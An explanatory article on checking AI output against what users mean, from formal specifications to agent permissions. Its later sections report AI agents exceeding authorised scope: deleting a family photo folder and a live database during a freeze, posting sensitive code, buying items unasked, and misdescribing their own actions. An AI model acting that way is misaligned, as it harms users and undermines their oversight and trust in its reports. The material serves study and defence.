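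The earlier methods fail mostly because they stop asking questions once the remaining programs agree on a fixed set of inputs, about 245 per task on average. Those programs can still differ on other inputs. Socrates analyzes whole classes of inputs, but it follows repeated operations only up to a fixed number of repetitions. The researchers therefore also checked the final programs by hand.

The perfect score depends on the right program always being among the candidates and on a simulated user always answering correctly. Socrates generates its questions in formal logic and uses GPT-4o to translate them into English. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of a mistranslation negligible in practice, but if one occurred, a person could answer the English question correctly and still eliminate the program she wanted.

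### From examples to full specifications

An example settles one case, and a specification can settle many. Lahiri uses the name *intent formalization* for translating what a person wants into specifications that software can check. He arranges these in a range, shown here for someone who wants only the numbers that appear once:

| Kind of specification | For "remove duplicates" | What it can capture | What it can't |
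|---|---|---|---|
| Example | [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4] | One case, in a form most people can judge | What should happen in other cases |
| Run-time check | After each run, software confirms that the result contains every number that appeared once and no others | A condition on every run that takes place | Errors on inputs that haven't come up yet |
| Full logical specification | A verifier proves that the condition holds for every possible list | A condition on all inputs | Wishes that are hard to state in logic |
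| Special-purpose language | The person's wishes, written in a narrow formal language, from which software builds the program | Everything the program must do, within one field | Anything the language has no way to express |

The later kinds cover more cases but are harder to write and read. The manager could easily judge a sample calendar, and she could probably approve a run-time check that every client call the assistant removes from a Friday reappears on another day. She is unlikely to read a page of logic. Systems such as Astrogator therefore show people formal queries that resemble English.

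Special-purpose languages work best in fields with settled rules. The 3DGen system has used language models to translate the written standards for 20 internet data formats into a formal language. Other software then builds programs that provably follow the formal version. Everyday requests have no comparable standard that defines, for example, what a manager means by "a clear afternoon."

Even an incomplete specification can be useful. In research that Lahiri describes, language models wrote conditions that the output of existing programs should meet, and those conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection. An established tool that infers conditions from program runs had missed some of these bugs.

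### Too strict or too loose

A specification is *too strict* if it rejects results the person would accept, and *too loose* if it accepts results she would reject. Papers often use "sound" and "complete" here, but not consistently. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it isn't too strict and complete if it isn't too loose. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the terms.

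Because only the user can say whether a specification is right, Lahiri recommends two substitute measures for software to apply, both of which start from results already known to be good:

- To find out whether a specification is too strict, check that it accepts all the good results.
- To find out whether it is too loose, alter the good results and count how many of the altered ones it rejects.

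The run-time check in the table comes from Lahiri and makes a useful test. His version requires every number in the result to appear exactly once in the original list, and every number that appears exactly once in the original to be in the result. For [1,2,3,2,4], the right answer is [1,3,4]. The altered results below are invented.

| Result | Does the check accept it? |
|---|---|
| [1,3,4], the right answer | Yes |
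| [1,2,3,4] | No |
| [1,3] | No |
| [4,3,1] | Yes |
| [1,1,3,4] | Yes |

The check accepts the right answer and rejects two of the four altered ones. It is too loose, because it accepts [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate. It also accepts [4,3,1], which is a mistake only if the person cares about the order, and only she can say whether she does. A tester who tried only the first two alterations would have given the check a perfect score. Lahiri therefore says that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

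Experts can miss such faults too. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice in the result. Expert reviewers labelled this "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it because it has no elements to break either rule. Given [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the program could return an empty list instead of [2,3]. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists.

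Automated testing found this fault, along with other labelling errors that people had missed. It could do so without anyone's input because an empty answer is wrong for anyone who wants the common elements of two lists that share some. But it could not have settled whether the common elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] are [2] or [2,2]. The specification allows only [2], so it is too strict for someone who wants [2,2]. The first measure would reveal this only if the known good results included such a case.

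Loose specifications seem to be common. Dai and colleagues cite a study of specifications that GPT-5 wrote for short Python programs. Of those that accepted a correct program, only 39.5 per cent rejected every faulty version the researchers tried.

### Checking without the user

People have limited time, so researchers have looked for ways to check a specification without asking them. The simplest is a majority vote. A model writes many specifications for the same request, and software groups the logically equivalent ones and picks one from the largest group.

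Dai and colleagues show how choosing the specification with the most votes can go wrong. The task was to find the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it, or to return −1 if there is none. They had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 specifications. The winning specification, with eight votes, accepted the right position but also accepted −1 every time. The correct specification got five votes. In the list [6,0,1,2,3], counting positions from 0, the right answer is 1, because the 0 there is smaller than the 6 before it. The winning specification would also approve a faulty program that skips position 1 and returns −1.

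Another approach is *back-translation*, in which a model turns the program or specification back into words and compares them with the original request. Sun, Cai and Kok (2025), in *Talk Less, Verify More*, used it to help a model correct its own work. Accuracy rose from 44.3 to 46.0 per cent on one set of database questions and from 10.3 to 12.3 per cent on another, but fell from 29 to 22 per cent on school maths problems. The samples were small, so the gains could be due to chance, and the models (CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5) were old. GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether two questions meant the same thing 93.5 per cent of the time, so Sun and colleagues concluded that the weak step was turning the code back into words.

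Monty, the system presented in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), compares the two texts clause by clause and combines the result with other checks. It also runs each candidate specification against the existing program. It keeps the best candidate that fits the program's behaviour and, since the program may be wrong, the best one that doesn't. If both look plausible, it asks the user about a case where they differ.

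On 416 tasks with the model Qwen2.5-Coder, 91.6 per cent of the specifications that Monty returned were right, compared with 75 per cent of the model's first attempts. The number of right specifications hardly changed (315 compared with 312), so Monty improved the percentage mainly by withholding doubtful answers. That is still useful to someone who would rather have no specification than a wrong one. With the newer GPT-5.5, on 96 of the tasks, the share that were right rose from 88.5 to 95.6 per cent.

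The back-translation score was a weak signal by itself. In a test with another model, it ranked a right candidate above a wrong one only about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Questions to the user played a small part, because Monty had two candidates to ask about, at least one of them right, in only nine of the 416 tasks. A program that knew the answer stood in for the user.

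Comparing texts also has a more basic weakness when a request is ambiguous, because a description can match the request's wording even if the program does the wrong thing. For example, a model could accurately describe a program that keeps one copy of each number as one that "removes duplicates from a list". That description would match the request perfectly, even if the person wanted only the numbers that never repeat.

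### Agreement between two unlike languages

Dai and colleagues' own method makes it harder for a model to repeat the same mistake. The model first writes ten specifications. Software cuts these into pieces and builds two new formal languages from them. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but never with the same structure. For example, a condition that takes one expression in one language might take two in the other. The model then writes ten more specifications in each language, and the system accepts one only if software can prove it equivalent to one in the other language.

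The researchers tested this on two sets of programming problems, with GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash. They counted a specification as right if it accepted the known good results and rejected the output of every faulty program they tried. The last two rows of the table show their figures averaged over all three model settings.

| | Majority vote | Back-translation | Two languages |
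|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems with an accepted specification | 73% | 65% | 30% |
| Harder problems with an accepted specification | 49% | 52% | 9% |
| Accepted specifications that were right, easier problems | 52% | 49% | 60% |
| Accepted specifications that were right, harder problems | 43% | 28% | 57% |

The two-language method's answers were right more often, but it gave an answer for far fewer problems. Withholding some answers was justified, because the model's first specifications included a right one for only 39 per cent of the easier problems and 13 per cent of the harder ones. The other two methods must therefore have accepted many wrong specifications.

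About four in ten of the specifications that the two-language method accepted were wrong by this measure, but many were nearly right. Its accepted specifications that weren't too strict rejected 98.6 per cent of the faulty programs on the easier problems and 96.2 per cent on the harder ones, compared with 92.8 and 78.3 per cent for those from the best alternative.

Requiring the languages to differ in structure seems to matter. When the researchers instead built each language from a random half of the first ten specifications, the share of accepted specifications that were right was 15 per cent lower than with the full method.

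### When agreement repeats a mistake

Agreement on a reading is strong evidence only if those who agree tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three models each misread 20 per cent of requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread the same request only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If they all misread the same requests, that figure rises to 20 per cent, and the second and third models add no evidence. Models tend to assume a person means what people usually mean, so thirty specifications may all contain the same misreading of an unusual request.

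A new language reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Dai and colleagues counted how often two wrong specifications contained the same mistake. On the easier problems, the rate was 25.2 per cent when the model wrote both in one ordinary language and 21.9 per cent when it wrote them in the two special languages. On the harder problems, it fell from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. Both special languages come from the same ten specifications, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of those ten was right.

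Liu and colleagues suggest that models are also biased towards specifications that look valid. On 66 tasks, they gave Monty sentences that deliberately described a program wrongly, and it had to formalise them as written. Qwen2.5-Coder's first attempt was right in 11 tasks, and Monty's final choice in only five. If someone wants something unusual, a model may change her request to something more normal, and the changed version may pass every automatic check.

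Disagreement between readings can be more useful than agreement because it shows what to ask the person about. One problem in Dai and colleagues' study was to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The rotations of "abc" are "abc", "bca" and "cab". The description doesn't say what to do if the word to look for is empty. When the model wrote specifications in the ordinary way, 13 of the 22 valid ones returned "true" for this case, and a vote would have hidden the ambiguity. All ten specifications in one of the special languages returned "true", while eight of the ten in the other returned "false". Neither majority shows what the person wants, but because they differ, the empty word is a useful case to show her.

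### How many cases are enough

Asking a person about one case where two readings differ can show which reading they meant, but it doesn't show how often the assistant's results differ from what people want. To estimate that, a developer needs a random sample of the cases the assistant will handle and a person to judge each result.

A simple rule applies if none of the results is a mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is *p*, the probability of *n* cases in a row without a mismatch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So about 300 randomly drawn cases without a mismatch support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent on cases of that kind. For other numbers, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

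| Random cases without a mismatch | Mismatch rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row uses the exact formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for small numbers. It shows that the manager can conclude little from five good Fridays. If a developer finds one mismatch, they need about 470 cases, including that one, to support the same 1 per cent limit.

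The rule applies only to the kind of case tested. Three hundred Fridays with only internal meetings are no evidence about client calls, and three hundred requests from one company may be little evidence of how people talk in another. The cases also have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one request don't count as ten cases. If the results are judged by another model rather than by the people who made the requests, the rule gives an upper limit only on how often the two models disagree.

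Random cases can miss a rare difference. If two readings differ on one Friday in 200, a random sample of 300 Fridays has a 22 per cent chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of including none on which they differ. A developer who suspects the difference can construct such a Friday and ask about it directly. It makes sense to use constructed cases to choose between known readings and random cases to estimate how often something else goes wrong. The estimate should exclude the constructed cases, because the developer picked them for being difficult.

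The manager won't look at 300 sample calendars, so one or two well-chosen cases are more practical for her. The sampling rule suits a developer who can spread the work over many users.

### Requests with no clear test

Software can only partly check whether a response meets some requests. Suppose the manager asks for a "friendly but professional" email telling the client that she has to move the call. The email must give the new date, it mustn't mention her train, and she may want it to be under 100 words. Software can check these requirements, but not whether she finds the email friendly.

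The model can still show her cases where readings differ. One draft might open with a joke and another with an apology, and she can pick the one she would send. *CodeAlignBench* (2025) used a similar procedure to study preferences about code. Thirty software developers saw pairs of programs that had passed the same tests, chose the one they preferred from each pair by their own criteria, and then wrote one or more instructions for improving the other.

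The written instruction matters because a choice alone doesn't show why the manager made it. If the draft with the apology is also shorter, she may have chosen it for its length. The assistant can ask her what would make the other draft acceptable, or show her two drafts that differ in only one respect. It should also let her reject both, because she may prefer one draft and still not be willing to send it.

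Her answers may be less stable than an answer about duplicates, because she may form a preference only when she sees the drafts. The assistant, or a developer testing it, can later show her a similar pair of drafts in the reverse order. If she then prefers the joke, her first choice was weak evidence of a lasting preference, though it was still a good reason to send the email she picked that day.

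A developer can also apply the sampling rule to matters of taste by asking people whether they would send a draft as it stands. If 300 people each approve a randomly drawn draft written at their own request, the rejection rate for requests like theirs is probably below 1 per cent. Nobody has to define "friendly" for this test, but each person has to read the draft before answering.

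## Checking an agent's actions against what the user authorised

The manager can read a draft email before she sends it. But if she gives an AI agent the whole job of clearing her Friday afternoon, it may take dozens of steps that she never sees. It might search her mail for the client's number, look at a colleague's calendar, cancel a meeting room booking and write to the client. Her request mentions none of these steps, so the agent has to infer at each one what she would permit, such as whether it may tell the client about her train or move a colleague's appointment to make room for hers.

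Her *authorised scope* is the set of actions she has permitted the agent to take for this task. It can differ from her intent. An agent could free her afternoon as she wanted but read private messages she hadn't permitted it to open, or it could stay within its permissions but cancel a call she wanted to keep. Scope also differs from access, because an agent may be able to delete her mail without having her permission to do so.

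*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents. In 261 of them, the agent went beyond what the user understood she had delegated. The more an agent does without involving the user, the less she can see, and she may regain control only after the damage is done. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

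### A small risk at every step

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the authorised scope at each step, and the steps are independent. Over 40 steps, the chance that it leaves the scope at least once is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent.

| Chance at each step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

To keep the risk of an error over 40 steps below 1 per cent, the agent would have to go wrong on no more than about one step in 4,000.

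The steps in a real task are seldom independent. An agent that reads "clear" as "cancel" at the start will probably carry the mistake through the rest of the task. Suppose the risk of a misreading is 1 per cent at each of 40 steps. If the agent goes wrong either at every step or at none, the risk for the whole task is also 1 per cent, but one misreading then spoils all 40 steps. If it never goes wrong more than once in a task, the risk is 40 per cent. A developer who knows only the rate per step therefore can't work out the risk per task and has to test whole tasks.

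### Leaving the scope without doing harm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, used a benchmark called AuthorizationBench to check whether agents stay within what the user authorised. Most safety tests for agents look for harm, such as lost data or leaked secrets. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives several emails and deletes a few promotional ones. They count this as a failure because Emily asked only for suggestions, even though she lost nothing.

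Each task has a "contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and one or more actions the user did not authorise. A run fails on authorisation if the agent takes any of those actions, whether or not it completes the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reports the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

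The researchers started with 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, from sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers. They used language models to turn each case into a task with simulated email, files and other services. They then made another 242 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. The pressure might be an old instruction that no longer applies, a tempting item next to the one the user asked about, or malicious text from a third party. The agent can always complete the task without overstepping, but no access control stops it if it tries to overstep.

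The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. The agent went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and agent program.

| Comparison | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
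|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from overstepping | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure | Malicious text: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before completing the task | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

The first two differences were not statistically significant. Agents overstepped the scope in 19.1 per cent of the runs in which they completed the task, so completing the task did not show that an agent had stayed within scope.

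The last row is consistent with the argument for asking when the stakes justify it, but it doesn't prove that asking helped. Agents may ask more often in tasks where they are already less likely to overstep. The simulated user also answered every question, however many there were, and always refused the forbidden action.

Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what they authorised in one of them. The benchmark doesn't support that claim about everyday use, because every task grew out of a known failure and put the agent under some pressure. The rate could instead be too low, because the judge counted only the actions listed in the contract and no run could last much more than five minutes or 35 turns.

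### Who decided what the user had authorised?

The user in each task is imaginary, so GLM 5.3 wrote a contract, based on the source case, setting out what that user had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the contract against the source. Both models were also among those tested. A third model played the user, following a script that stated the user's "true intent" and the actions to refuse. People approved the plans for new variants, and two annotators reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks. One judged all 35 to be well designed, and the other judged 33 of them to be.

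Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the runs. A person checked 100 of them and agreed with the model about authorisation in 97. In one of the other three, a performer had asked an AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this went beyond the request, while the model treated the extra details as context. A real performer could have settled the question, perhaps by saying that the AI agent could share the venue but not the ticket tier.

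The 19.2 per cent is therefore how often agents did things that models, with some human review, judged the user had not authorised. Most users would probably agree with that judgment for a request like Emily's, but it is less reliable when the request is ambiguous. One of the benchmark's 14 kinds of pressure is a phrase with two plausible readings, and the contract stipulates which one the user meant.

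### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started from users' own complaints. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and had GPT-5.1 look for cases in which an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted them into 23 categories, including these five:

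| What the agent did | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the task ("unsanctioned scope expansion") | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. Complaints about missing confirmation outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one, but people may be more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary prompt. Participants in a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users considered needless questions among the least serious failures. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it.

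The sample leans towards programmers. The classifier missed about a third of the failures that people found in a set of 95 posts, but 95 per cent of its flags were correct.

Survey participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints will under-represent the failures that matter most. One participant who had dealt with an agent overstepping now reviews the record of its changes instead of trusting its summary. This is sensible, because in another 10.3 per cent of the reported failures the agent misdescribed what it had done. Anyone checking an agent's actions should work from a log that the agent doesn't write.

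### What people stop when they supervise

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, the day's tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

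One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set their own rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
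|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Own rules blocked significantly less overreach than approving every action. The difference from model review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The 35 people with their own rules faced a total of 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 automatically, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who refused 66 and approved 133. In total, the rules and participants stopped 97 actions and allowed 148.

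So most of the misses came from people saying yes when asked. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postpones the decision. "Never" rules can be too blunt, and they blocked 11 actions that the task required. But that can't fully explain why participants mostly chose "ask". Every attempt to access private information was overreach, yet only 10 of the 35 participants ruled it out, though they had to choose without knowing which actions the agent would attempt.

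Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 participants with an "ask" rule for sending approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The call seems helpful, and approving an action authorises it. But 15 of the 31 also approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. In 56 cases, a participant had to decide during the simulated day on an action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds or, as with read-backs, accepted what was in front of them without much thought. No real money or data was at stake, so people might be more careful in their own lives.

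Participants reported feeling in control in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them.

### A permission that was recorded correctly

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, let Meta's AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed a deal without his knowledge and gave the buyer his home address.

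NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9.15 pm and sent several messages. At 9.27, he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and he left at 9.38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and told Robb what had happened. The price is unclear, because the screenshots show a listing at CA$15, while the Indian newspaper Mint reports an offer of $600 and mentions a price display error.

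Robb first said he had never approved the arrangement. According to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, he then went through the records with Meta's team. During setup, Muse had asked for permission to send messages to buyers, either once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting a particular offer. Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy controls, and that it would make the permission prompt clearer.

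Robb took "always" to mean that Muse could always answer buyers but would still ask him before making a deal. Muse acted as if it could send any message, including one that made a deal. Under both readings, Muse could tell a buyer that the keyboard was still available, but only under the second could it accept without asking Robb when the buyer wrote, "I'll take it. Can I come tonight?" If the setup screen had shown Robb that message with a proposed reply, he could have rejected the reply.

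Comparing the log with the recorded permission wouldn't have revealed the problem, because accepting an offer is also sending a message. Someone would have had to compare the log with what Robb expected, which nobody had recorded. Afterwards, he told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. If he had said this at the start, Muse would have had a limit that covered the case.

The false claim that he was at home is a separate fault, because permission to send messages, on either reading, does not include permission to mislead the buyer.

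The public evidence is Robb's account, his screenshots and Meta's response, which can't show exactly why Muse acted as it did. Meta also runs a separate program, Sentinel, on the same machine as each user's agent. According to PPC Land, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel decides when to ask the user. None of the published accounts explains what Sentinel did that evening. It may have treated "Always" as sufficient approval.

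### Comparing planned actions with the request

A second model can compare each planned action with the request before the agent carries it out. For the model-review group in Yan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the actions before the study began. It received the participant's task, the preceding events, the current request and a neutral description of one action at a time, and could allow the action or refer it to the participant. It didn't receive the simulated assistant's dialogue, so the assistant's wording couldn't influence its decisions.

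The model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to participants. Those ten were all seven cases of overreach and three required actions that it didn't need to refer. Participants then approved 142 of the 308 overreach actions referred to them, or 46 per cent.

Suppose a long task has 40 steps, each with a 1 per cent risk of leaving the scope the user authorised. The risk that at least one step does so is 33 per cent. If a checker flags 90 per cent of these steps and the user always refuses them, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent per step and 4 per cent for the task. If she approves 46 per cent of the flagged steps, the risk for the task is still about 19 per cent. The checker will also raise false alarms. If it queries 2 per cent of permitted steps, there is a 55 per cent chance of at least one needless question in 40 steps, and frequent false alarms may teach her to approve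 without reading.

Yan tested the checker on only 18 scripted actions, with one decision on each. Yan also cites a study in which automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

This method can fail when the request is ambiguous, because the checker compares actions with the request rather than with what the user meant. If the manager's agent reads "clear" as "cancel" and plans to cancel the client call, a checker that reads the word the same way will approve the plan. The checker is more likely to catch the mistake if it also has the record she wrote beforehand, which rules out meetings before 9 am and losing the client call.

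| Planned action | Compared with "Clear my Friday afternoon" | Compared with her record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Move the one-to-one to Monday at 10 am | Allow | Allow |
| Cancel the client call | Allow, on one reading | Block |
| Move the client call to Monday at 8 am | Allow | Block |
| Tell the client about her train | Unclear | Still unclear, so ask |
| Delete old notes attached to the one-to-one | Block | Block |

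The record changes the result for two of the five actions, both of which she would object to. It doesn't help with the fourth, because she wrote down why she needed the afternoon free but not whether the client could be told.

### Misreading a limit and disregarding one

An agent that oversteps may have misunderstood what the person permitted, or it may have understood the limit and acted against it. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen for about $31. It may have misread "find" as "get", as a hurried human assistant might.

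In another reported case, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database while under an explicit freeze on changes. It then reported that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". No ordinary reading of a freeze permits deleting a database. But the agent's report doesn't prove that it was tracking the freeze when it acted, because models can recognise a mistake afterwards that they failed to avoid. It may have lost track of the instruction among many others.

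A developer could investigate by recreating the situation just before the action in a sandbox and running the model many times:

1. Ask it, without letting it act, whether the limit permits the action. If it usually says yes, it has probably misread the limit.
2. If it says no, let it continue the task and see whether it takes the action anyway.
3. If it does, repeat the limit immediately before that step. If the violations stop, the model had probably lost track of the limit. If they continue, the limit isn't controlling what it does.

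This procedure is a suggestion and needs testing. The larger studies don't separate these causes. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark recorded only whether the agent took a forbidden action, so the 19.2 per cent may include cases of each cause. Mittal and colleagues list ignored instructions separately from work outside the task, but a user who sees an ignored instruction can't tell why the agent ignored it.

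The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer wording or a clarifying question can correct a misreading. If the agent can state a limit correctly but acts against it anyway, explaining the limit again probably won't be enough, and software outside the model has to enforce it. For example, the manager's calendar could let the agent move events but not delete them. The agent then couldn't delete the client call however it interpreted her request, but it could still move it to 8 am on Monday.
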